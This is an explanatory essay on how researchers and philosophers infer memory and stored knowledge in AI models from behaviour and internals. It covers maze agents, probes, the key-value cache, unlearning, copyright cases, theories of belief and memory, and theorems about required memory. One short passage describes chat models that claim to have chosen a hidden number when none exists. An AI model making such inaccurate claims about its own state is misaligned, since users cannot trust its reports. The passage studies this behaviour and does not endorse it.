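# Inferring stored knowledge and memory in AI models from behaviour and from internal state

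## What it means for a model to store something about the past

AI models often act on information that is no longer in their input. A game-playing agent returns to a door it passed a minute earlier, or a chatbot recites a poem from its training data. People usually explain this by saying that the model remembers the door or knows the poem. This is a claim about what is inside the model, but it usually rests on behavioural evidence, which is whatever an observer can learn from the model's inputs and outputs alone, including how quickly or efficiently it succeeds. Researchers with access to the model can also read or alter the numbers it computes while it runs. What either kind of evidence proves depends on what "remembers" means, and a very small task is enough to show several possible meanings.

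### A light, a corridor and a fork

An agent (a program that receives observations and chooses actions) starts at one end of a corridor, next to a light that shows red on half the runs and green on the rest. It walks to a fork at the far end, where it must turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. A correct turn scores 1 and a wrong turn scores 0. The fork looks the same on every run.

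Without information about the light, the agent can only guess. If it turns left with probability p, it succeeds on a red run with probability p and on a green run with probability 1 − p, so its average score is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is. An agent that retains the colour can score 100%. But if a mirror at the fork keeps the light visible, an agent that retains nothing and simply reacts to its current observation also scores 100%.

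Researchers call this kind of task a T-maze. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a 2001 test of long-term recall in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding good outcomes. The task is hard because it is partially observable, meaning that the current observation leaves out something the agent needs to make a good choice. The mirror removes that difficulty, so a good score is no longer a sign of memory. Regret is how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible. The guessing agent has an average regret of ½ per run, while the agent with a memory and the agent with a mirror both have none.

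Some memory tests have unintentionally let agents use their surroundings in place of memory. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a video-game task in which a column serves as the cue and acid on the floor steadily drains the player's health. An agent without any memory learned to keep the column in sight the whole time, even in a room full of walls that blocked the view from many angles. An agent can also use its own position to keep track of the cue. If it walks along the left-hand wall after seeing red, it only needs to register which wall it is next to when it reaches the fork. The T-maze in *Low-pass Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) rules this out by preventing the player from acting on the cue for a set number of steps and then moving the player to the centre of the maze.

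### Dependence, carrying and use

Someone who says that the agent at the fork "remembers the light" could mean any of three things:

- The action depends on the past. Had the light been green, the agent would have turned right instead of left.
- The model carries the information. Something inside it, between the light and the fork, differs between red runs and green runs.
- The model uses what it carries. That internal difference is what sends it left or right.

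Only dependence holds for the memoryless agent with a mirror. Carrying can also hold without use. Suppose an agent learns the task in a corridor with no mirror, then trains further in a corridor that has one. It may still carry the colour when it reaches the fork, even though it now uses the mirror to choose its turn. An observer who counts correct turns cannot tell this agent from the other two.

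An observer who controls the inputs can learn more than one who only watches. If the observer covers the mirror, an agent that relied on it drops to 50%. If the score stays at 100%, and the agent's position doesn't reveal the cue either, then something inside the agent must differ between red and green runs. The alternative is called aliasing, which means giving two different histories the same memory state, so that the agent must treat them alike. An agent that aliases red and green can only guess. Watching alone is sometimes informative too. In the simulated T-maze of *More Than Irrational* (2025), an agent with no memory guessed without going to look at the cue, and one with a 70% chance of losing its memory learned to go back and check.

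Agents with a memory can outscore agents without one for reasons other than the information they store, so comparing their scores is limited evidence of what they remember. Tao and colleagues ran simulated movement tasks in which some agents received the full state of the body and others only part of it, such as positions without velocities. More often than not, agents with a memory and partial information beat memoryless agents with full information. The memoryless agents already had any facts about the body's state that a memory could have supplied, so some other property of the networks must account for at least part of the gap.

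Two tools test more directly whether a model carries information and whether it uses it. A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from another model's internal state. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that it is typically a linear classifier or a shallow neural network. In the corridor, a researcher could record the agent's internal state halfway along on a thousand runs, train the probe on most of them to predict the colour, and test it on the rest. If the probe predicts well, the colour is decodable, meaning a probe can recover it whether or not the agent uses it. An intervention is a deliberate change to internal state or weights, made to see whether behaviour changes. The researcher could copy the halfway state from a red run into a green run. If the agent now turns left, it was using that state. If it still turns right, the mirror or something else is determining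 the turn.

Philosophers make a similar distinction when they ask what makes an internal state a representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four jointly sufficient conditions: the state carries information about some feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause the behaviour. Yetman takes no position on whether all four are necessary. "Information" here means mutual information, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the average uncertainty about X and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. The colour of the light has an uncertainty of 1 bit. If the colour can be inferred with certainty from the agent's state at the fork, no uncertainty remains, and the state carries the full bit.

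That condition is easy to meet, so Yetman adds the others. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but someone navigating by the map uses only the information about the streets.

### Four places where the past can be

According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), information from training exists in the weights, the numbers that training fixes, and information from the current input exists in the activations, the values a model computes as it runs. This is the usual division, though the paper notes that it slightly oversimplifies. In the corridor, the rule "red means left" is in the weights because it held on every training run. The colour on today's run can't be in the weights because it came up after training ended.

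Some systems keep updating their weights during use. In *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning*, Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave four small language models sets of 50 examples built around invented words. In one condition, the models read the examples as context; in another, they were briefly trained on the examples and then answered without the text. When asked for a fact from the examples, every model answered correctly every time using context, but at most 5% of the time using updated weights. The updated weights did better on some tasks that involved learning a rule.

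A model's internal state is its activations, including any it carries from one step to the next. The amount of information this state must hold can change during a task. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider a robot that sees which side of an object to grasp and which of two slots to put it in, and then waits. The robot needs 2 bits while it waits, 1 after the grasp and none after the placement. If the slot will be displayed again before the robot needs it, the robot doesn't have to store that bit. They also show that measuring only part of a network's state can miss stored information. One compressed summary of the state contained only 1.06 of the 2 bits the task required, because the unmeasured part also carried history.

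The transcript is the text a language model receives at each step, including its own earlier outputs. It may contain material the user never sees, such as a developer's instructions. The model does not need to store a fact that is in the transcript, because it receives that fact again at each step.

Finally, the wider environment can hold information about the past, for example in a saved file, a note, a footprint or the mirror. External memory is the general term for such information held anywhere outside the model, including in the transcript. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as an observation from which one can infer an earlier observation. Its example is a reader who folds down the corner of a page. Anyone who sees the fold knows that the page was once unfolded, and the reader doesn't need to memorise the page number.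 Martin, Mince and colleagues have also run experiments with visible trails.

Which of these places matters most depends on the design of the model. A recurrent network carries forward a memory, which Tao and colleagues write as m_t = μ(o_t, a_t, m_{t−1}), a function of the latest observation, an action and the previous memory. At the fork, the network has only m and the current view, so if the colour is in neither, the network cannot recover it. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, takes in a window of earlier inputs. If the corridor is not too long, that window still includes the red light when the transformer reaches the fork. A transformer that turns the right way may therefore have looked up the colour on arrival, which makes it more like the agent with the mirror than the agent with the memory.

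### The key-value cache

One component of a transformer, the key-value cache, does look like a private memory. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes two lists of numbers at each layer, a key and a value. When it processes a later token, how well that token matches each earlier key determines how much the corresponding value contributes to the computation. Recomputing the keys and values at every step would be slow, so the system saves them in the cache, which grows as the conversation goes on and can persist from one turn to the next.

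With fixed weights and ordinary processing, though, the transcript determines everything in the cache, which serves to speed up generation. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, states as a lemma that the entry at position i is KV_i = F(t_1, …, t_i), where F depends only on the model and t_1 to t_i are the tokens so far. The proof takes a line or two because every operation between the tokens and the entry is deterministic. It follows that a model should produce the same output without the cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models. They had each model generate 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable next token, and the outputs were identical.

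Two conversations with exactly the same wording therefore leave the same cache, so what a model carries from one turn to the next can differ only if the wording differs. This holds even with random sampling, because a random pick affects later steps only through the token it adds to the transcript.

The cache can hold more than a copy of the text. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports what happens when one field in a prompt changes after the model has read it. Refreshing only that field's cache entries recovered almost none of the correct decision, while recomputing the entries for the tokens after the field recovered all of it. Those later entries held conclusions the model had already drawn from the old value.

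In one sense, a transformer also retains everything in its prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under standard training two different prompts almost surely leave the model in different states at the last token. In principle, that final state identifies the entire prompt, including words that don't affect the answer. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) had made a related point about older language models, whose representations contain as much information about a sentence's linguistic properties as the sentence itself does. Since a transformer's state almost always contains the information in its prompt, the main question is whether the model uses it.

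The proviso about ordinary processing matters because a system may delete a passage from the transcript but keep the cache entries for later text. As *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026) points out, those entries can still encode the deleted passage. To measure how much can survive, DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, gave five models a secret code followed by filler, kept only the newest 512 cache positions, and asked for the code, scoring four candidate answers so that chance was 25%. Once the code's own entry was out of reach, Mistral 7B still picked the right answer 97% of the time, Muse Glimmer 100%, Llama 8B 82%, and two Qwen models 47% and 32%. When the researchers recomputed everything from the last 512 tokens of text, accuracy fell to about chance as soon as the code had left that text. The remaining text no longer determines such a cache,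 although the full history does, and the transformer has become a kind of recurrent network.

### Lost facts, copied books and hidden choices

Practical disputes about AI models often depend on which claim is being made, or which place it concerns. A developer who trains a model to stop giving some piece of information wants to know whether the information has left the weights or only stopped appearing in answers. Information can stop appearing in answers while it is still in the weights. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), further training made a network less and less likely to produce certain rules of a grammar while a linear probe on its internal state still had an accuracy close to 1. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) cites several studies suggesting that many methods for removing knowledge mostly suppress it, and that a little retraining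 can bring it back.

Copyright courts have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it in its weights. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, describe two recent decisions. A German court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not incorporate copies of the pictures in dispute. They expect courts to settle on a functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if it is straightforward to extract the work. The model's behaviour would then decide the legal question, whatever its weights are like.

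Anyone applying such a test first needs to know that the text came from the weights. Szpunar (2026) is an advisory opinion to the EU's Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, where a press publisher complains that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles and that the Gemini chatbot reproduced them. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained the models on those articles. The chatbot had presumably retrieved them from the web when users asked, which puts them in the transcript, and Szpunar treats that as a separate legal question.

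Hidden choices are the hardest of these cases for an outside observer, because the choice may not appear in any text. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies chat models that say they have thought of a number when no number appears in the transcript. If the model later names seven, it may have chosen seven only when the user asked for the number, rather than when it said it had thought of one. The later report alone cannot rule out this kind of deferred commitment.

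## Philosophical arguments about reading memory from behaviour

Anyone who asks whether a chat model had really chosen the number seven before naming it assumes that choosing, believing or remembering takes more than behaving in the right way. Philosophers disagreed about this assumption long before language models existed. They have mostly discussed belief, but their arguments also apply to much of what people call memory, since someone who remembers that Paris is in France has formed a belief and kept it.

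### Patterns and inner items

People who play against a chess computer predict its moves without looking at its circuits. They assume that it wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a sensible move, and their predictions are mostly right. Daniel Dennett, the best-known defender of interpretationism, held that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour reliably, and that there is no deeper fact to find. One argument for this view is that people successfully attribute beliefs to one another all the time, and did so for thousands of years before anyone could look inside a working brain. However, as Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Deflating Deflationism*, a view as permissive as Dennett's might count even very simple systems, such as chess computers and basic chatbots, as true believers.

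In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Eric Schwitzgebel defines a believer as someone with the relevant pattern of tendencies in experience and thought as well as behaviour. The blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) gives the example of a person who believes there is beer in the fridge. They tend to go to the fridge when they want a beer, and to feel surprised if they find none. An observer sees only the behaviour, so even for a dispositionalist it is evidence of the belief rather than the whole of it. On this view, the mechanism that produces the tendencies doesn't affect whether someone has the belief.

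Representationalists think a belief is an inner state with a certain content and causal role. Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to say which such state causes an action, a question dispositionalists don't have to answer. When Cynthia gets up for a beer, the cause might be a representation that there is beer in the fridge, that there is beer on the bottom shelf of the fridge door, or that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge.

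One argument for representationalism is that patterns of behaviour need explaining. Yetman borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. A representation of the feeder's location helps explain all these trips, whereas an explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ for each. *Against dispositionalism* appeals to psychology and defines belief partly by the general rules under which people acquire, store and change beliefs.

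Much of this dispute is about the word "belief". Suppose two models would behave identically in every possible situation, but one uses a single stored item and the other uses a patchwork of separate ones. The two sides could agree on every fact about these models and still disagree about whether the second has the belief. Whether a particular model has a single item is a factual question, though. If it does, altering that item should change the model's direct answers, inferences and advice together, whereas altering one piece of a patchwork should change only one kind of answer.

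Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for internal representations of belief for practical reasons. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such representations, but argue that the usual ways of measuring a person's beliefs from behaviour don't work for language models. An economist can find out how confident someone is in a claim by asking them to announce a confidence x, then paying them 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If their real confidence is p, their expected payment is p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²). Its derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so they do best by announcing x = p. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. However, researchers can read and change every number inside the model.

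Herrmann and Levinstein call an internal state belief-like to the extent that it meets four criteria:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, the state mostly separates true sentences from false ones.
- Coherence: a reading of the state gives the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite results for a sentence and its negation.
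- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy and coherence are not enough, even together. On almost any list of settled facts, "true" coincides with "believed by most Westerners", so a state that tracks popular opinion could look both accurate and coherent. Early belief probes did turn out to track something other than truth. To illustrate the use criterion, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state.

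These criteria apply to a model at a single moment, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how its beliefs at different times should be related. That is a gap where memory is concerned, because a model could meet all four criteria at the start and end of a conversation by working out the same answer twice, without having kept anything in between.

### Block's lookup table

A more radical worry is that even perfect behaviour might reveal little about the processing behind it. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, attacks the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument has five steps:

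1. English has a finite number of words and a person can type only so many in an hour, so there are finitely many possible hour-long typed conversations.
2. In some of them, everything one party writes is sensible. A very large team of programmers could in principle list all of these, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When an interrogator types sentence A, it finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues like this for the hour.
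4. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but its programmers thought of every reply in advance. Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
5. So a capacity for sensible responses is not sufficient for intelligence. Whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

The argument is weaker against claims about memory. Suppose the interrogator gives their name as Ann or Bob in the first line and asks at the end what it was. The machine can answer correctly only if it follows a different stored conversation in each case, so it must either keep track of its place or look back at a record of what the interrogator typed. Proofs that some tasks require memory rest on similar reasoning. But because the table can also answer correctly, we cannot conclude from a correct answer how the machine arrives at the name or whether it understands the question.

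Such a table would be enormous. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word sentences and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Each extra sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, so there are 10 to the power 15T conversations of T sentences. Block also describes a smaller machine that stores a branching tree with one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only the interrogator's sentences multiply the number of entries.

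| Sentences exchanged | Conversations in the full list | Replies in the tree, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 6 | 10⁹⁰ | 10⁴⁵ |
| 20 | 10³⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 100 (about an hour) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

The observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. The list exceeds that number by the sixth sentence and the tree by the twelfth. Even if an interrogator could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each of 50 turns, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ possible sequences of remarks. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated the physical limit on a memorising machine from the capacity of space and time to hold and transmit information. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) reports that such a machine could pass only tests lasting a few seconds at most.

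Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. Amending that claim to require that the system also avoid this explosive growth would concede his main point, because the new condition is about internal processing. This seems right, and it means that limits on size can't be used to defend a purely behavioural definition of intelligence. They do help an observer assess a real model. If the model fits on a known number of chips and converses well for an hour on topics chosen after its training, it isn't a complete table. It could still be a small table with some added tricks, which Block suggests borrowing from ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by reacting to key words.

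The speed of the replies wouldn't necessarily reveal that a program uses a lookup table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, observes that a person takes longer to work out 40,803 ÷ 203 than 347 + 702, but the table could store a delay with each character to mimic this. Several interrogators would learn more by comparing their conversations, since the same table governs all of them.

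McDermott's main objection is to the fourth step. Nobody has to imagine the replies, because an automatic procedure could convert a working computer model of a mind into a table with the same outputs. McDermott argues that we should grant this optimised version any mental states we grant the original. *Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism differently, on the grounds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. No conversation with the machine could settle the disagreement between Block and McDermott, because they could agree on every word it would type.

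Experiments can test whether a language model works by lookup. Yetman describes Othello-GPT, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers retrained it with a quarter of the game tree missing and then tested it on ordinary games. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% before, although many of the test sequences were absent from its training data. Defenders of the lookup view can reply that a model retrieves approximate matches. For example, a translation program that has stored "kitten" might match the new word "kitty" to it because they share pairs of letters, and so correctly produce the French "chaton". Yetman answers that the stored letter pairs are plausibly representations already. The two sides may then be describing the same mechanism in different words.

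### Traces and notebooks

Block's machine responds to the past, but that may not be enough for remembering it. *Remembering* (C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, 1966) sets out the causal theory of memory, which holds that a person remembers an event only if they experienced it, can now represent it with some accuracy, and do so because the experience left a trace that helps produce the representation. The trace must also correspond in structure to the experience, somewhat as a record's groove corresponds to the music.

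One of their examples shows why they require a memory trace as well as a causal connection. Kent has a car accident and describes it to Gray. A second accident wipes out Kent's memory of the first, so Gray repeats the description to him. Kent eventually forgets that conversation but can still say what happened in the first accident. The first accident is among the causes of what Kent now says, but the causal chain runs through Gray, and Kent doesn't remember the accident.

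A language model that rereads its own earlier words in the transcript closely resembles Kent, but the key-value cache complicates the comparison. With the cache on, an unbroken chain of internal states connects the model's first reading of a sentence to its later use of it, whereas with the cache off, the model reads the sentence again each time. On the causal theory, the first arrangement could therefore count as remembering and the second as being told again, even though both give the same output.

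Kourken Michaelian (2016), in *Mental Time Travel*, argues that remembering doesn't need a trace of the event. On this simulation theory, remembering is imagining an episode from one's personal past, using a system that reliably gets such episodes right. Stored information usually contributes, but none of it has to come from that episode. Part of the case for the theory is that human recall involves a lot of construction. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a standard experiment in which people study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later confidently report having seen "sleep", which was not on the list. Sarah Robins (2016), in *Misremembering*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same experiment. She argues that the mistake depends on having retained something about the list, since otherwise people would have no reason to come up with "sleep" in particular.

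If a reliable system accurately reports an event of which it has no trace, Michaelian can call this remembering and Martin and Deutscher can't, but that part of the dispute is about how to use the word. How often people or machines recall things this way is an empirical question. If a report depends on a trace, erasing the trace or replacing it with the trace of another event should change the report. If the system rebuilds a likely past from general knowledge, erasing the trace should not change the report, and errors should be concentrated in reports of unusual events. A chat model that names seven may be rebuilding the choice it would probably have made. Even on Michaelian's view, it wouldn't be successfully remembering a choice if it had never made one.

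In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) treat memory as a stored record but allow the record to be outside the head. Inga wants to see an exhibition, recalls that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he looks up the address in a notebook and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as biological memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it. Not every written record would qualify, but Otto always carries the notebook, can consult it easily, trusts it automatically, and wrote the address down because he had accepted it earlier.

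In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004), Robert Rupert replies that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. For example, people who have learned one set of word pairs find it harder to learn new pairs that reuse some of the same words, but old entries in Otto's notebook don't make it harder for him to write new ones. This difference is observable, but whether it disqualifies the notebook as memory depends on how finely one defines memory.

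The question comes up in practice when a chatbot keeps a file of notes about its user. If the software loads the file into every conversation and the model relies on it, Clark and Chalmers's argument gives good reason to say that the whole system remembers the user's birthday, though the network alone may not. Most of the disagreement goes away once people say whether they mean the system or the network. Deleting the file would show whether the date is also stored elsewhere.

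### How much weight to give a language model's behaviour

Ordinary shortcuts are a more realistic threat to inferences from behaviour than giant lookup tables. Yetman imagines Maha driving home from work on a memorised route when her partner asks her to collect their children from school, which she has never driven to from there. She gets home with the children. She may have used a map, but she may also have tried every possible road or taken every right turn out of habit. If she had come home without them, she might still have had a perfect map and run into construction work. Timing the trip would help rule out trying every road, and blocking one of the right turns would expose the habit.

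Yetman nevertheless thinks that behaviour can justify attributing representations to a model. In a conference abstract, Yetman argues that representations are key to explaining robust, systematic and flexible performance, especially on tasks for which the model received no worked examples. These representations are sub-personal, meaning they belong to part of the system, as a mental map or a feature detector does, and needn't amount to a belief of the whole system. Benchmark scores alone don't establish what the representations are, because a model can score well without the underlying competence or score badly despite having it. The strength of the inference depends on which alternative explanations the tests have ruled out.

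Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, uses probability to ask when behaviour is evidence of an ability. People are quick to see minds in machines, and some researchers guard against this with what Rushing calls the overattribution heuristic. According to this rule, behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think it relevant. Let H be the claim that a system has some ability, such as understanding language. Let E be its success on a test, and let A be an attribute that theory connects with the ability, such as a link between the system's words and the world. Rushing breaks the rule into four conditions:

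1. P(H | E) = P(H). Success alone is no evidence of the ability.
2. P(H | E, A) > P(H | A). Success is evidence if the attribute is present.
3. P(H | not E, not A) < P(H | not A). Failure is evidence against the ability if the attribute is absent.
4. P(H | E, A) > P(H | E). The attribute strengthens the case for the ability after a success.

Together, these conditions imply that P(A | not E) > P(A | E), so the attribute is more likely after a failure than after a success. By the second and third conditions, success makes the ability more likely whether or not A is present. But the first condition requires the ability's overall probability to stay the same, so success must make A less likely, which offsets the increase.

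For example, suppose that if A is present, the probability of understanding is 80% after a success and 60% after a failure, and that if A is absent, these probabilities are 20% and 10%. For the overall probability of understanding to be 40% in both cases, the probability of A must be one third after a success and 60% after a failure. By this reasoning, a dustbin's failure to respond would be a reason to think that it has A.

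Rushing also rejects a weaker rule, under which success raises the probability of the ability by a tiny amount ε. The difference between P(H | E) and P(H | not E) is then ε / P(not E). If this difference is also tiny, Rushing argues, the same absurdity follows in most cases. If it isn't, P(not E) must be tiny, so impressive behaviour was almost certain from the start.

The exceptions leave a sceptic more room than Rushing suggests. A sceptic could think that the ability is nearly impossible without A, and that only 2% of the systems that pass the test have A, compared with 0.1% of those that fail. Success would then make both A and H more likely, but H would remain very unlikely because A is so rare. The sceptic can therefore consistently treat behaviour as weak evidence, and the disagreement is over how rare A is.

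Rushing advises considering how each theory of the system's workings would produce the behaviour, and revising the theories when the behaviour is surprising. For the agent at the fork, a researcher might start with equal probabilities that it guesses, relies on a mirror, or carries the colour in its internal state. A guesser has a 1 in 1,024 chance of making ten correct turns in a row, so ten correct turns reduce the probability of guessing to about 0.05% and leave the other two at almost 50% each. Another thousand correct turns wouldn't make either of those two more likely than the other. If the researcher covers the mirror and the agent makes another ten correct turns, the probability that it relied on the mirror drops to about 0.1%.

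Grzankowski and colleagues defend the everyday habit of saying that a chatbot knows or believes something. In one of the two debunking arguments they consider, critics point out that a model solves a problem but fails a slight variation of it. But such failures can have other causes. For example, models have had trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry" because their input may split the word into chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is closer to a problem of perception than of reasoning.

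Predicting the next token can also be a logical task, as it is when a model supplies the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". A critic who appeals to the model's origins and says that it only predicts the next token therefore hasn't shown that it isn't also performing logical tasks. Grzankowski and colleagues do accept that a model's origins can undercut the evidence from its behaviour in some cases. For example, training text full of people describing their experiences plausibly explains why a model describes experiences, whether or not it has any.

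Modest inflationism accepts everyday descriptions of chatbots as having undemanding mental states, such as knowledge, belief and desire, by default unless evidence overturns them, but is more cautious about consciousness. This is a sensible default for someone who wants to predict what a chatbot will say, but it leaves open what the model has stored. Its proponents' example of an undemanding account of belief comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and requires an internal state with the right content and causal powers. On that account, a user who says that a chatbot knows the date of a battle is making a claim about its internal state, which correct answers support but don't establish. On Dennett's account, what the user says is true as long as it reliably predicts what the chatbot does.

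## Proofs that good performance requires memory

Some tasks are impossible to do well without a record of the past, and a proof of this can cover every agent, whatever is inside it. If two histories require different behaviour later, an agent that treats them alike must go wrong after at least one of them. The same reasoning applies to Block's machine, which can give the right name at the end of a conversation only if Ann and Bob have led it along different paths.

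### Counting the states a task requires

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, gives the minimum number of memory states needed by a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and then answers yes or no. Two strings need different states if some continuation would make the correct answer yes for one and no for the other. Otherwise, the machine can treat them alike. This rule sorts all possible strings into groups, and the smallest machine that always answers correctly has exactly one state per group.

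Suppose the corridor now contains a row of lights, each red or green, and the agent doesn't know how many there will be. At the fork, it must turn left if the number of red lights was a multiple of three (counting zero) and right otherwise. An agent needs different states for having passed no red lights, one and two:

| Red lights passed | A continuation that separates them | Correct turns |
|---|---|---|
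| 0 or 1 | The fork comes next | Left after 0, right after 1 |
| 0 or 2 | The fork comes next | Left after 0, right after 2 |
| 1 or 2 | One more red light, then the fork | Right after 1, left after 2 |

Three states are also enough. An agent that has passed three red lights faces the same possible futures as one that has passed none, so it can return to its starting state. Telling three states apart takes about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), however long the corridor is.

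An agent that has passed one red light and an agent that has passed two should both turn right if they are already at the fork. They need different states only because later events might require them to act differently, so a memory can be necessary well before it affects behaviour.

If the rule changes slightly, so that the agent must turn left only when it has passed equally many red and green lights, the agent has to track the surplus of one colour over the other. In a corridor of unlimited length, the surplus can be any size, so no finite number of states is enough.

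The theorem applies to machines that never make a mistake and receive only the symbols as input. Most agents make mistakes, often in environments where even the best choice sometimes fails. More recent proofs allow for this by assuming that regret is low rather than zero.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970) made a broader claim about control in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and response together determine an outcome. Regulation is successful if the outcome varies as little as possible, as measured by its entropy (the average uncertainty H used earlier). They proved that the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each event.

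To prove this, suppose one of the most successful regulators sometimes gives two different responses to the same event, and these lead to different outcomes. Moving some probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't among the most successful. All its responses to a given event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without changing that outcome.

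Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule a model of the system, in a weak sense of the word. They concede that some regulators do equally well without following such a rule, but describe these as "unnecessarily complex". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule can be trivial, assigning the same response to every event. A paperweight, for example, responds in the same way to every breeze and still keeps the papers in place. The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* calls the 1970 title and summary misleading, since people who make a model of a system usually try to reconstruct its variables. The theorem doesn't require memory either, because a rule that maps events directly to responses can work without retaining anything.

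*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every good regulator, but it changes what counts as a model. The agent has an internal state, and it is a good regulator if it and its environment can start in some condition from which they stay within acceptable limits forever. An observer can then interpret each internal state as a belief about which states of the environment are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new input. One such interpretation lists, for each internal state, the states of the environment that can accompany it while everything stays within limits. A paperweight that holds paper down in any wind up to a gale has only one internal state, so its "belief" is always that the wind is somewhere between still air and a gale.

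Virgo and colleagues accept such trivial models. They also stress that the model belongs partly to the observer, and another observer could attribute a different one to the same agent. This is close to Dennett's account of belief, which they cite as an inspiration. But it means that having a model in this sense is only weak evidence that an agent has stored anything.

### Recovering a model of the environment from choices

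Richens and colleagues consider agents that can pursue many different goals, and prove that such an agent's choices reveal how its environment works. They define a world model as a set of estimates, with limited error, of the environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability is the probability P that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

Their assumptions are fairly strict. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose its actions at random. It receives a goal made up of steps, and the number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ bounds the agent's regret.

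In the proof, the agent must choose between two incompatible ways to succeed. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and that a researcher wants to learn this probability from the agent. The researcher sets the agent the goal of either pressing the button ten times and having the door open at most r times, or pressing it ten times and having the door open more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of these options.

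When r is 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than r times, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". When r is 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most r times, so the agent chooses "at most 7". The agent switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one of the average. The researcher can therefore conclude that the average is between 6 and 8, so the probability that a press opens the door is between 0.6 and 0.8. With 1,000 presses in the goal, the same reasoning gives the probability to within 0.001. The researcher learns all this from the agent's first moves, without pressing the button or watching the door.

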